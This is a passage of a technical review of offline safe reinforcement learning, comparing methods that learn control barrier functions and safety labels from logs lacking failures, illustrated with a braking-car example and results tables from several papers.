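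If the steps before a cut are labelled unsafe, the number to include depends on the car's speed, so no fixed window suits both 10 m/s and 20 m/s. If the car held 10 m/s until the cut at 6 m, it was 15 m from the barrier nine steps earlier and could still have stopped with 5 m to spare. The right window at this speed is about four steps. At 20 m/s, the car needs 40 m to stop, and the right window for a cut at 6 m is about 17 steps.

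A wrong unsafe label is also hard to correct. The feasible Bellman operator takes the larger of h(s) and the next state's value, so a step with h = 25 keeps that value even if it leads to a state from which another driver in the log stopped safely. If a state breaks no rule but a later violation is unavoidable, its high value should come from the states that follow it. Setting h high at that state bypasses this calculation.

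An intervention is still evidence of danger, since a supervisor who lifts the barrier judged the situation dangerous. The strength of that evidence depends on how cautious the supervisor is, and the recording alone does not show whether the judgement was right. Leaving the steps unlabelled helps only if their labels can be inferred from the rest of the data.

### Spreading a few labels to the steps before them

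*Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data* (Yu, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for making that decision, developed for robot collisions. The method learns a barrier function B, which is positive on the safe side, from a mixture of safe trips and collisions. It labels every state on a safe trip as safe and the collision state as unsafe. It leaves the nine steps before the collision, 1.8 s in the paper's simulations, unlabelled at first. After initial training on the labelled states, it labels those steps as follows.

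1. An auxiliary network proposes the command that leads to the highest B at the next step without leaving familiar states.
2. A known model of the robot's motion computes the next state under that command.
3. If B is positive there and a separate check accepts the state as in-distribution, the earlier state becomes a safe example. Otherwise it becomes an unsafe one.

The check uses two classifiers that share most of their weights, with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9, and a state must clear both. Without the check, the method would rely on B alone, and B may be wrongly positive in places that no trip visited. Labels would then spread from that mistake to earlier states.

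For a car 12 m from a wall at 10 m/s, the best command is full braking, and after one step the car is about 11 m away at 9.5 m/s. If a safe trip in the log passed close to that second state, the rule labels the original state safe. If no trip did, the rule labels it unsafe, even if the brakes could have stopped the car in time. Like pessimism about unlogged actions, the rule treats uncertain cases as unsafe. It improves on a fixed unsafe window, which depends only on how soon the collision came, by taking into account whether the car could have avoided it.

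Yu and colleagues tested the method on a wheeled robot moving among pedestrians. They drove it by hand for 40 minutes (about 15 minutes of successful trips and 25 minutes of failures), then ran each controller 30 times.

| Controller | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues' method | 93.3% |
| Standard learned barrier | 46.7% |
| Potential field (steers away from nearby obstacles) | 80.0% |
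| Two standard robot navigation systems | 80.0% and 86.7% |

The new method succeeded in 28 runs and the standard learned barrier in 14, a difference that is hard to attribute to luck. The gap to the better navigation system is only two runs. The new method also differs from the standard barrier in more than its labels. The standard method trains on whatever command the driver gave, so a single overcautious or careless command distorts the barrier, while the new method trains on the best command available. The robot test does not show how much each change contributed. In simulation, Yu and colleagues could switch off parts of the method, and removing the in-distribution check noticeably slowed learning.

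Yu and colleagues also found in simulations that learning improved quickly with even a small number of unlabelled trips, which suggests that the uncertain steps are worth keeping. They explain that the states known to be safe may come from conservative driving far inside the true boundary, while the uncertain steps often involve aggressive commands that cross it.

However, they studied collisions and left out recordings that a supervisor cut short. The method needs some states labelled unsafe, but on the test track the supervisor always lifts the barrier in time, so every label would be safe. The two classifiers and B could then fit the data by accepting everything, and the unlabelled steps would become safe one after another, as if the team had labelled them safe from the start.

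Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, instead score each logged step in hindsight. They multiply each cost in the next H steps of the same trip by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps until that cost occurs, and take the largest result as the score. With γ set to 0.95, a step becomes an unsafe example if its score exceeds 0.5. Since a cost label is 0 or 1, and 0.95¹³ is 0.51 while 0.95¹⁴ is 0.49, a step is marked only if a violation is recorded within the next 13 steps, however large H is.

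The window can mark too many states as unsafe or too few. Suppose a distracted driver approaches the wall at 10 m/s without braking, with steps of 0.1 s. The score marks the last 13 m as unsafe, though the car could have stopped from anywhere beyond 10 m. At 30 m/s it marks the last 39 m, but the car needs 90 m to stop, so the states between 39 m and 90 m become safe examples even though a crash is unavoidable. A longer window would reduce the error at 30 m/s but increase it at 10 m/s. The score reflects the outcome of the logged trip, whereas feasibility depends on the best outcome still possible from each state.

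Tao and colleagues assume that every doomed state leads to a violation within some fixed number of steps, which holds for the car if its speed has an upper limit. This limits how far ahead one must look, but a recoverable state can still be scored as unsafe because the driver was careless. Their method trains a classifier on these labels and adds pessimistic estimates of reward and cost. They report competitive rewards and better safety than earlier methods on DSRL, though this result is for the whole method on logs with many violations. If a log has no violations, or ends just before them, every score is zero.

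### Judging whole episodes against a budget

A label can also cover an entire episode, marking whether its total cost exceeded the permitted limit, or budget. This limit on total cost is separate from the physical boundary 10 m from the wall. A log can contain many collisions but few episodes with a total cost near the budget.

*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) studies what can be done without a cost label for each step. It assumes a labeller who can tell which of two short clips is safer and can judge whether each episode in a small sample went over budget.

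1. A network learns a safety score for each state from the comparisons, so that the clip with the higher total is likely to be the safer one.
2. Each episode's score is the average over its states.
3. The labeller judges 200 episodes drawn at random, which gives one bit per episode.
4. A statistical test starts with the top 15 per cent of episodes by score. It checks whether the judgements rule out, at the 10 per cent level, that more than a quarter of this selection is over budget. If so, the test moves on to a larger selection, and it stops at the first one that fails.
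5. A policy copies the largest selection that passed.

The test is exact because the log is finite and the sample is random. Suppose the strictest selection has 300 episodes, 30 of which are in the labeller's sample. If 76 of the 300 were over budget, just above a quarter, the chance of finding four or fewer among the 30 would be about 8 per cent, and the chance of finding five or fewer about 18 per cent. The selection therefore passes if at most four of the 30 are over budget.

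The procedure has at most a 10 per cent chance of certifying a selection that is more than a quarter over budget. Haroon and Fleming checked this by repeating the random draw 2,000 times for each combination of task, training seed and sample size, and the highest rate of false certification was 7.8 per cent. The 10 per cent limit applies to all draws, including those that produce no certificate, so a large share of the certificates issued can still be false. On a task with a four-legged Ant robot, fewer than 1 per cent of draws produced a certificate, and all of those certificates were false.

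Haroon and Fleming ran the procedure on 15 DSRL tasks. The copied policy met the budget on 12. A policy copied from all the episodes that were truly under budget also met it on 12, but that requires a judgement on every episode. The procedure issued a certificate on only four tasks. On the other 11, it reported that it could not certify a selection and fell back on a cautious one. CDT, a sequence model that reads a cost on every step, met the budget on five tasks. When they retrained CDT on certified selections from the four tasks, all 36 runs were safe.

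The certificate applies only to the training data, so the learned policy can still exceed the budget. For a Swimmer robot, only 14.5 per cent of the selected episodes were over budget, but the policy trained to imitate them had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. The permitted share of over-budget episodes is also large. At a limit of 5 per cent, the procedure certified none of the tasks, so it cannot yet support anything close to a rule that a system must never break.

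Haroon and Fleming ran a control experiment that bears on binary labels more generally. They reweighted single steps using either the learned score or one of two exact scores, the per-step cost label and the discounted future cost. Neither exact score did better than the learned one on any of nine tasks. On all five speed-limit tasks, the cost stayed within budget with the learned score but exceeded it with at least one exact score, reaching 235 against a budget of 20 for the HalfCheetah robot. They attribute this to the way the learned score spreads rare costs onto neighbouring states, which in effect turns a binary signal into a graded one that falls as a violation approaches.

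Their comparisons came from the benchmark's own cost function, so comparing two clips with no cost would give no information. A person could still tell which of two safe clips came closer to the wall. On the gentle drivers' log, such judgements might be the only graded signal about danger, but Haroon and Fleming did not test human labellers. The certificate would pass easily on this log, since nine clean episodes in the sample are enough to rule out a share above a quarter. It would confirm that the drivers stayed within budget but give no information about the state at 12 m.

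Sequence models like CDT have trouble at the edge of the budget for another reason. They learn which action followed a given remaining cost in the log, and at run time the user sets the starting remaining cost to the budget. If few logged episodes had a total cost near the budget, the model has few examples to imitate. In *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) correct this by discarding the episodes over budget and adding a constant to the remaining cost in each of the others so that it starts at the budget. With a budget of 10, a remaining cost that ran from 3 down to 0 now runs from 10 down to 7. The actions stay the same, and the model learns to respond to a budget of 10 with the full range of safe behaviour in the log.

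The method met the cost limit on 35 of 38 DSRL tasks and earned the highest reward among safe methods on 20. Su and colleagues also removed its parts one at a time on nine tasks. Removing the shift raised cost on nearly all of them. Keeping the over-budget episodes raised cost markedly and made results less stable. The method failed on three tasks in which a robot circles close to a boundary. Su and colleagues attribute these failures to the logs, where high reward came with high cost and there were few examples of precise control near the boundary.

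Su and colleagues also prove a bound on expected cost, but it assumes that the policy's planned cost stays below the budget by a margin and that prediction errors over an episode add up to less than that margin. Staying within budget follows almost directly from these assumptions, which they acknowledge can fail in unfamiliar states.

The remedy does not help with the gentle drivers' log, because every episode has a total cost of 0. The filter discards no episodes, and the shift sets the remaining cost at every step equal to the budget. The model would learn to imitate gentle driving and to ignore the remaining cost, which never changes.

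## Negative samples made from the edge of the data

Several methods make up for missing failures by creating unsafe examples. They assume that careful operators stay where it is safe, and they treat the states just outside the logged data as unsafe. This gives the learner unsafe examples to train on with the gentle drivers' log, but it also makes the learned boundary depend on the drivers' habits.

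### What a barrier function must satisfy

Most of these methods learn a control barrier function B, whose sign is the reverse of V_h. Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, list the three conditions that B must meet for a given safe set:

1. B is zero or positive at every state in the set.
2. B is negative at every state outside it.
3. At every state, some available command satisfies the filter condition given earlier, that the rate of change of B plus κ(B) is zero or more.

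The rate condition lets the system stay in the set. At the edge, where B is zero, it requires a command under which B does not fall. Further inside, B may fall, but the allowed rate shrinks as B approaches zero. Castañeda and colleagues note that the guarantee still holds if this condition is met only inside the safe set.

For the car with firm brakes, B = d − v²/10 works. Braking at b m/s² changes B at a rate of −v(1 − b/5). At 12 m and 10 m/s, B is 2, so with κ(B) = B the condition requires braking at 4 m/s² or more. At the same speed, the driver may coast at 25 m, where B is 15, but must brake fully at 10 m, where B is 0. The plain distance to the wall, B = d, fails because it changes at a rate of −v however hard the driver brakes. At 6 m and 10 m/s, for example, no command satisfies the condition.

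If commands enter the equations of motion linearly, a computer can solve about a thousand times a second for the closest command that satisfies the rate condition. The hard part is finding B, especially the states where it should be negative.

### A guarantee inside the covered area

Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, learn B from safe trajectories of a system with known equations of motion.

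1. They place a ball of radius ε around every logged state. The union of the balls is the covered area, all of which must lie where the rule holds.
2. They wrap a thin layer around the covered area, fill it with sample points and treat these as unsafe. The points need no actions, so a grid or random draws will do.
3. They fit a function that is positive by a margin at logged states and negative by a margin at the layer's points. At each logged state, it must also satisfy the rate condition with some room to spare under the command the expert gave there.

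These requirements concern a finite set of points, and the proof extends them to the states in between by limiting how steep B can be. If B has Lipschitz constant L, it changes by at most L per unit of distance. If B is also at most −m at every sample point in the layer, and every state in the layer lies within δ of a sample point, then B is at most −m + Lδ throughout the layer, which is negative whenever δ is less than m/L. The same argument covers the positive states and the rate condition.

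In Robey and colleagues' two-dimensional example, B can have a slope of up to 9 in the layer, given a margin of 0.3 and a spacing of 0.033. The rate condition is stricter, because its margin of 0.01 and spacing of 0.017 allow a slope of only 0.6. They checked the example by computing slopes at the sample points, although the theorem requires a bound over the whole ball around each point.

B needs a gentle slope, but a logged state right next to the layer would force it to drop from positive to negative over a very short distance. Robey and colleagues stop requiring B to be positive at logged states close to the layer, so the certified region is smaller than the area the data covers. In the example, the rule allows any state whose two coordinates are both at most 1. The demonstrations cover a ring with radii from about 0.13 to 0.47, and the learned region is a ring from about 0.23 to 0.40,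 with roughly half the area.

If all the conditions hold, a system that starts in the learned region and follows the filter stays there forever. The theorem holds even if the layer is safe, because the negative labels only close off the region. For the gentle drivers, a region that ends near 25 m would be valid whether or not the brakes fade.

The proof also needs a lot of data. If 100 points are enough for one dimension, the car's two dimensions need 10,000 and a six-dimensional system needs a trillion. Robey and colleagues expect demonstrations to reduce this number by concentrating on the states that matter.

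Robey and colleagues' six-dimensional test simulated two aircraft that must stay at least 0.5 units apart. They drew the unsafe samples from states where the aircraft were within 0.55 units of each other, which requires knowing the 0.5-unit rule, rather than from the edge of the data. They learned one barrier from 400 automated runs and another from people playing a browser game. Both barriers steered the aircraft away from each other for every starting position tried, though a barrier derived by hand let them pass closer together.

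The centre of the ring in the ring example is safe, but no expert went there, so the method surrounds it with samples labelled unsafe too. Robey and colleagues drop the samples in such a hole if every path from it to a real violation must first cross the certified region, where the filter takes over. This fixes gaps inside the data, but it doesn't help the car at 12 m, which has no certified region between it and the wall.

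Sampling a layer around an irregular cloud of points is hard in many dimensions. Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, instead look for the edge among the logged states. For each state, they count how many other states have it among their k nearest neighbours. States at the edge of the cloud have lower counts than states in the middle, so they relabel the states with low counts as unsafe.

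They tested this on lane keeping in CARLA, a driving simulator, with k = 200 and a threshold that relabelled 40 per cent of the expert's safe states as unsafe. On a course that supplied no training data, one run ended in a collision, even though the controller knew the car's state exactly. On the gentle drivers' log, this relabelling would put the boundary beyond 25 m, because it marks as unsafe some states from which the drivers did stop.

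### Labelling the results of unlikely actions

Castañeda and colleagues do not assume that anyone knows the equations of motion, or even the state. Their system sees only camera images, from which they learn a world model like the one Nakamura and colleagues used. Nobody knows what a sensible disturbance of its latent states looks like, so they disturb the actions instead:

1. Fit a behaviour-cloning model that gives, for each logged state, a probability density over actions.
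2. At each logged state, draw candidate actions at random and look up their densities.
3. Keep the candidates whose density is below a threshold.
4. Use the dynamics model to predict the state one time step after each kept candidate, and label that state unsafe.

They use a single step to keep the negative samples close to the data, which makes for better training. The barrier then minimises

w₁ · average of [ε₁ − B(x)]⁺ + w₂ · average of [ε₂ + B(x̃)]⁺ + w₃ · average of [ε₃ − (Ḃ(x,u) + κ(B(x)))]⁺

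Here [z]⁺ is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The logged states are x, the logged actions are u, and the negative samples are x̃. Ḃ is the rate of change of B that the dynamics model predicts. The weights w and margins ε are settings. The first term raises B at logged states, and the next lowers it at negative samples. The last penalizes any logged action that violates the rate condition, so that the filter allows as much as the logged data support.

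If we ignore the rate term, the sum of the other two terms over a small patch of states is linear in B between −ε₂ and ε₁, so it is smallest at one end. B therefore ends up positive where w₁ times the density of logged states exceeds w₂ times the density of negative samples, and negative where it is less. The boundary lies where these two products are equal, and neither density depends on whether there is a wall.

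Castañeda and colleagues tested the filter on two simulated tasks. In the first, a round robot crosses a room, seen from above, with a square obstacle in the middle. Its controller heads straight for a goal, even through the obstacle. In the second, a car with a forward camera drives through a corridor with four right-angle turns, and its controller always drives straight ahead. One rival filter rejects any action whose behaviour-cloning density is below a threshold. Another rejects actions on which several dynamics models disagree. Intervention is the total squared change a filter makes to the commands.

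| Filter | Room: time in collision | Room: intervention | Corridor: time in collision | Corridor: intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.72% | 0 | 81.00% | 0 |
| In-distribution barrier | 0.28% | 109 | 1.56% | 278 |
| Density filter, loosest threshold | 35.60% | 86 | 21.94% | 714 |
| Density filter, strictest threshold | 2.48% | 189 | 8.78% | 751 |
| Model disagreement, safest threshold | 42.88% | 53 | 78.60% | 43 |

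In the room, the collision figure includes time the robot's centre spent outside the walls. The barrier beat the density filter, although both rely on the same kind of density model and the density filter was given the true state. This is good evidence for the rate condition. A density filter checks each action separately, so it can let the system drift, one plausible action at a time, to a place where no plausible action is left. When that happened, the filter applied the controller's original command unchanged, which also worsened its results.

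The room was a favourable setting for treating the edge of the data as the safety boundary. The robot obeys velocity commands at once, so it can always stop, and no safe state leads inevitably to an unsafe one. The log held 5,000 short runs of random movement, from which Castañeda and colleagues had removed every run with a collision or an exit from the room. Random movement fills the free space, so the edge of such a log is close to the edge of the obstacle. In the corridor, by contrast, a person drove, and collisions alone do not show how much usable road the filter ruled out. Castañeda and colleagues point out that training enforces the conditions only at a finite set of points, so the method has no guarantee like that of Robey and colleagues.

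### Lowering the barrier without labels

A negative label forces B below zero. Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, only lower B at unlogged states, and the other loss terms determine its sign. They borrow the idea from conservative Q-learning, an offline method that lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the log.

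At each safe logged state, they draw actions uniformly at random and predict the next state for each with a learned dynamics model. They then add to the loss a soft maximum of B over these predicted states:

τ ln( sum over sampled actions v of exp(B(x′_v)/τ) )

As τ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary maximum. With τ = 0.7 and three predicted states whose B values are 1, 0.2 and −0.5, about 70 per cent of the downward push goes to the first state, 22 per cent to the second and 8 per cent to the third. The penalty therefore falls mainly on the unlogged states with the highest current B values, that is, those treated as safest.

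Conservative Q-learning also subtracts the value of the logged action, which pushes that value up. Tabbara and Sibai block this upward push so that the penalty cannot change B at logged states. When they allowed it, the average collision rate on an image-based navigation task rose from 1.3 to 46.7 per cent.

Their log contains both safe and unsafe trips, with a label on every state, so the penalty supplements real negative examples. They compared three barriers that share most settings: an ordinary neural barrier without the penalty, the in-distribution barrier, and their own conservative one. In two of the four environments, a robot must reach a goal without hitting a round obstacle, and its input is either its position or an overhead image. The table averages results over two controllers, one cloned from all the trips and one from only the safe trips.

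| Filter | Position: reached goal | Position: runs with a collision | Image: reached goal | Image: runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 14.1% | 95.0% | 29.0% |
| Ordinary neural barrier | 94.5% | 0% | 73.0% | 11.0% |
| In-distribution barrier | 8.7% | 1.7% | 97.0% | 12.0% |
| Conservative barrier | 94.1% | 0% | 90.0% | 0% |

The penalty made no visible difference when the robot had access to its position, since it already avoided every collision with the ordinary barrier. The labels also made that task easier. Tabbara and Sibai labelled a state safe if it was at least 3 units outside the obstacle's edge, which is one second of travel at the robot's top speed, and unsafe if it touched the obstacle. They left the band in between out of training. The zero of B can fall anywhere in that band without contradicting a label, so the lack of collisions does not show how accurately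 the barrier located the obstacle. In the image task, they labelled the whole band unsafe, which builds in a wide margin.

The band is defined by the measured distance to the obstacle. A log that stops at 25 m also leaves out a band, but nobody knows where that band's inner edge lies.

When the robot knew its position, the in-distribution barrier kept it from its goal in over 90 per cent of runs. Tabbara and Sibai explain that the trips in this log run close together, so an unlikely action on one trip often leads to a state that another trip visited, and that state then counts as both safe and unsafe. The method did better with images, which overlap less between neighbouring trips. Castañeda and colleagues had a near-perfect room result on a similar robot, so the method seems to depend heavily on the log and the settings.

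The other two environments are the Swimmer and Hopper robots, which must stay under a speed limit. The costs below are relative to a limit of 20 speeding steps per episode, and the filter results are averages over five controllers.

| Method | Swimmer cost | Swimmer reward | Hopper cost | Hopper reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1.49 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Ordinary neural barrier | 2.34 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
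| In-distribution barrier | 5.10 | 0.39 | 2.23 | 0.35 |
| Conservative barrier | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| FISOR (no separate controller) | 0.01 | −0.08 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Cloning safe trips only, no filter | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.57 |

The conservative barrier was the only filter that lowered the average cost on both robots. FISOR was even safer but earned almost no reward. The last row matters most for anyone who can tell safe trips from unsafe ones, because a controller that simply copied the safe trips stayed far below the limit and earned the most reward. Adding the conservative barrier to that controller lowered the Swimmer's cost to 0.03 and left the Hopper's about the same. Tabbara and Sibai developed the conservative method and also ran the methods they compared it with, but they picked the best settings for the in-distribution barrier as well as for their own.

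They also tried labelling every sampled successor unsafe, however likely the action. For both robots and both network sizes, the average cost was higher than with no filter. The filter uses the slope of B as well as its sign, and where labels conflict the slope can point in any direction, including towards a higher speed. Too many unsafe labels can therefore make the robot speed up instead of making it overcautious.

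Tabbara and Sibai did not test a log without failures. On the gentle drivers' log, only the penalty would lower B. It lowers B beyond 25 m but does not determine where B crosses zero. They report that classifying unlogged states as unsafe takes some tuning of τ and the penalty's weight, so if the penalty is weak, the car could be classified as safe all the way to the wall.

### Unlikely actions and dangerous ones

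An action can be unlikely because it is dangerous or because nobody needed it, and the procedure of Castañeda and colleagues treats both cases the same way. For example, a gentle driver, recorded every 0.1 s, might be 25 m from the wall at 10 m/s. Two of the random candidates might be coasting and full braking, neither of which the drivers did at that point, so the method labels both resulting states unsafe. Coasting leads to 24 m at 10 m/s, which is dangerous if the brakes fade. Full braking leads to about 24 m at 9.5 m/s, which is safe in every world because even a gentle driver needs only 22.6 m to stop from that speed.

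The labels can make even less sense far from the wall. Suppose every driver cruises at 10 m/s until it is time to brake. The log then contains no slow cars 60 m from the wall, so a state at 60 m and 3 m/s lies outside the data even though it is very safe. B falls as the car slows down there. If a controller brakes early because a child is standing near the road, the filter may override it and keep the car at its usual speed. This is worse than lost reward, since the filter blocks a safe action only because the logged drivers never took it.

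The edge of the data is a good guide to the safety boundary only when the demonstrators pushed up against it. Random movement in the room did, and racing drivers who brake at the last moment would too. The gentle drivers did not, so the edge at 25 m reflects their habits in all three worlds. On the open road, the filter would never let the car drive past the place where they park.

A filter that learns the demonstrator's habits can still be useful. The edge of the data is the right boundary for keeping a cloned controller out of situations its training never covered, because the controller is unreliable there whether or not the car is in danger. Castañeda and colleagues present their method as a way to stay in-distribution and leave the judgement of what is safe to the demonstrator. It is a mistake to read the resulting boundary as the limit of what the car can do.

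### One interrupted recording

The method also assumes that the demonstrations contain no state from which the system is bound to fail, even if it has not failed yet. Castañeda and colleagues collected the corridor data by hand to ensure this. An operator who intervenes at the last moment violates the assumption, even when following every rule.

Suppose that on the test track, where a supervisor can lift the barrier, a distracted driver coasts towards it at 10 m/s. The supervisor lifts it when the car is 9 m away, and the recording ends. Full braking from 9 m would have overrun by a metre. The recording adds 16 states to the log, from 24 m down to 9 m, and the method treats all of them as safe. It affects each part of the training:

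- The term for logged states raises B all the way in to 9 m.
- The rate term uses the driver's own command at each step, so it trains the filter to accept coasting towards the barrier.
- The behaviour-cloning model learns that drivers coast at 15 m. Full braking there is still unlikely, so its result, about 14 m at 9.5 m/s, becomes a negative sample, although the car could stop from there with 5 m to spare.

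The training data now mark the path to the crash as safe and the way out as unsafe. A network trained on a large log might smooth over one such recording and keep the boundary near 25 m. But no other logged trips come this close, so there is no careful driving to outweigh it, and a busy track would produce many similar recordings.

With this recording in the data, no function B can meet all the conditions of Robey and colleagues. At 9 m, the logged command takes the car out of the covered area, and the rate condition under that command keeps a positive B from reaching zero on the way. But B must be negative in the layer outside, so it cannot be positive at 9 m. The same reasoning applies to each earlier state in the approach, back to cruising states that ordinary trips also used, where B has to be positive. The proof therefore gives no certificate until someone removes the recording.

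A recording cut at 12 m would cause the same contradiction, even though the car could have stopped. The check detects that the log does not show how the trip could have continued safely, but it cannot distinguish an unrecoverable state from a recoverable one.

### Threshold, number of steps and distance

Changing the settings for the negative samples so that fewer unsafe states are classified as safe also causes more safe states to be classified as unsafe. One of these settings, the density threshold, determines which actions count as unusual. Suppose the gentle drivers' braking at 25 m is normally distributed with a mean of 2 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s².

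| Density threshold | Braking that counts as normal | Does coasting give a negative sample? | Does full braking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 to 2.7 m/s² | yes | yes |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.7 to 3.3 m/s² | yes | yes |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.2 to 3.8 m/s² | yes | yes |
| 10⁻¹² | −0.2 to 4.2 m/s² | no | yes |

A high threshold puts many negative samples among states that other drivers visited, which shrinks the region and creates conflicting labels. A low threshold lets the region extend too far outwards. In this example, as the threshold falls, the dangerous action, coasting, stops producing negative samples before an emergency stop does, because coasting is closer to the drivers' habit. At a threshold of 10⁻¹², only cars that speed up towards the wall still produce negative samples on the dangerous side.

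The region also depends on how consistent the drivers are. If their standard deviation were 0.1, a threshold of 10⁻⁴ would accept only 1.5 to 2.5 m/s², so more consistent drivers would get a smaller region for the same car. Tabbara and Sibai trained three in-distribution barriers for the Swimmer, and the best thresholds were 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹². They evaluated their filters in a simulator, which is not possible with only a log.

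The number of simulated steps sets how far the samples reach beyond the data. One coasting step of 0.1 s from 25 m gives a sample at 24 m. If the recorder records every 0.02 s, as in the room task, the sample lies at 24.8 m, so the thickness of the unsafe layer depends on the recording interval. Training puts no label on states beyond the layer, so B could be positive again at 12 m.

Simulating more steps makes the layer thicker but labels more safe states as unsafe. Five coasting steps reach 20 m, which covers more of the approach. Twenty steps of full braking leave the car parked 15 m from the wall, where the method would label it unsafe. Long simulations need another way to decide which endings count as failures, such as a written rule.

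The radius of the balls has a similar role in the method of Robey and colleagues. A radius of 2 m would extend the covered area at 10 m/s from 25 m to 23 m from the wall. If the brakes hold, this recovers 2 of the 15 m lost. If the brakes fade, a car at 23 m overruns by 2 m. The rate condition under gentle braking does not hold there, so the proof would fail for the larger radius. The unproven methods have no such check. A large radius can also cover a hazard. If drivers pass a bollard on both sides at a distance of 1 m, balls of radius 1.2 m cover the bollard. Robey and colleagues prevent this by requiring the rule to hold throughout the covered area, but someone has to know where the bollard is to check this.

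## Written rules, physics and simulated failures

The edge of the gentle drivers' log reflects their habits, so we need other information to find the true boundary. For the car, a map and the maker's data sheet are enough. The map shows a wall at the mark, which gives h = −d for every state, including those nobody visited. The data sheet gives full braking as 5 m/s², which determines the next state after any command, including an emergency stop nobody made. Together they put the boundary 10 m from the wall for a car at 10 m/s, without any recorded failures.

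| What the learner knows besides the log | Boundaries at 10 m/s that still fit |
|---|---|
| No car of this type brakes harder than 5 m/s² | anywhere from 10 m to 25 m, or none |
| The same, and there is a wall at the mark | anywhere from 10 m to 25 m |
| The brakes do reach 5 m/s² | 10 m, or none |
| The brakes reach 5 m/s² and there is a wall | 10 m |

This boundary does not depend on the log, but the log can still be used to train a driving policy. A method like FISOR could take V_h = v²/10 − d as given and learn only the reward values and the policy from the drivers' data.

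The boundary is only as accurate as the braking and delay figures used to calculate it. If the brakes reach 4.5 m/s² instead of 5, the boundary moves from 10 m to 11.1 m at 10 m/s, and from 90 m to 100 m at 30 m/s. A delay of 0.1 s before the brakes act adds another 1 m at 10 m/s and 3 m at 30 m/s. An engineer who is unsure of these figures can assume the weakest plausible brakes and the longest plausible delay. This makes the safe region smaller than necessary, but by an amount the engineer can calculate.

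The formula is this simple because the car has two state variables and one obvious best action. Systems that also steer, balance or carry a load rarely have a formula, and many have too many state variables for a numerical solver on a grid.

### Failures from a known model

Even without an exact formula, engineers can often write down a barrier function that is correct but too cautious. *Learning a Better Control Barrier Function* (Dai, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2022) starts from such a barrier and trains a network to estimate the difference between it and the true one. For the car, the cautious barrier could be d − v²/4, which assumes gentle braking. The network would then learn a correction of 0.15v², or 15 m at 10 m/s.

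Dai and colleagues assume that they have an accurate model of the system, and they use it to produce failures without causing any:

1. A filter that uses the current barrier corrects the task controller's commands.
2. Every few steps, the method simulates what this filtered controller would do next. If the simulation breaks the rule, the method stores the unsafe states, and a slower planner that looks 20 steps ahead takes over.
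3. When the system comes close to the limit, the method also simulates the task controller without the filter, which usually breaks the rule and so yields more unsafe states.
4. The network learns to give high values to safe states and negative values to unsafe ones. Errors on unsafe states usually count for more.

When safe data far outnumber unsafe data, the network could fit them by giving every state a positive value, much like the collapse of FISOR's critic. Dai and colleagues guard against this by penalising large corrections to the cautious handwritten barrier, which preserves its negative values. In one test, a mass on a line had to stay below a speed of 3, and the handwritten barrier enforced a limit of 2. In another, a controller balanced a ball on a beam while keeping the angle within a limit. They report safe controllers that were less conservative than the handwritten barriers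 allowed.

The simulated failures are only as accurate as the model. If the real brakes are weaker than the equations assume, the simulation will show the car stopping in situations where the real car cannot, and the method has no step that would detect the error.

### From a written rule to a cost function

PROCO, the method of Xue and colleagues, learns a dynamics model from the log, so it does not need equations of motion. A language model writes the cost function from a description of the rule. The prompt includes the meaning of each number in the state and an instruction to write a short program that returns 1 for an unsafe state and 0 for a safe one. It also specifies that the program should be slightly stricter than the rule, so that near misses count as unsafe.

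PROCO then tests the program on data. The program must flag all 100 unsafe steps that Xue and colleagues held out for each task, and between 10 and 30 per cent of the safe steps in the log. If it fails, the language model receives the result and tries again, up to ten times. If no version passes, PROCO uses the one that flags the most unsafe steps and comes closest to the permitted range for safe steps.

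In one task, a robot must push a box without coming within 0.3 m of a hazard or touching a pillar. The language model, GPT o4-mini, needed three attempts:

| Attempt | Unsafe if a hazard is within | Unsafe if a pillar is within | Safe steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 m | 0.45 m | 2% |
| 2 | 0.60 m | 0.75 m | 40% |
| 3 | 0.45 m | 0.60 m | accepted |

The retained failures can reveal what the rule leaves out. The walking robot Walker2d must stay below a speed of 2.34, but its state records only the speed at the end of each step, which can be lower than the speed during the step. A program with a 5 per cent margin caught 98 of the 100 unsafe steps. The second version used 10 per cent and caught 99, and the third used 15 per cent. Nobody could have found this mismatch from the rule's text or from safe steps alone.

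The language model is used only before policy training, and from then on the cost function runs as ordinary code. Xue and colleagues note that a person could write the cost function instead. On one of the car robot's tasks, ten rounds of revision took 12 minutes of a total of about two hours and 40 minutes.

### Simulating failures one step ahead

With the cost function in place, PROCO relabels the logged steps and adds simulated ones:

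1. It trains seven networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, then keeps the five that predict a held-out fifth of the data best. Several models trained for the same task are called an ensemble.
2. It draws 50,000 logged states, takes the current policy's action at each with some random noise added, and predicts one step ahead. It does this ten times over.
3. It labels a simulated step unsafe if any of the five predicted next states is unsafe under the cost function.
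4. It keeps the simulated sequences that contain a violation and discards the rest.
5. It trains the feasibility critic on the logged and simulated steps together. For simulated steps, it uses the worst of the five predictions:

Q_h(s,a) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{ h(s), max over the five s′ of V_h(s′) }

The reward values and the policy use only the logged steps. Since PROCO discards simulated successes, an error in the dynamics model can cause a false alarm or a missed danger, but it cannot add a false success to the training data. Xue and colleagues prove that, at each logged state, the feasibility value with PROCO is either positive or at least as high as it would be without PROCO. Their proof treats the expectile as a quantile, whose sign depends only on how many values are positive. The sign of an expectile also depends on how large the values are, so the guarantee is approximate for the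 method as they run it.

### Why a stricter rule helps

Xue and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the value that PROCO assigns to a doomed state:

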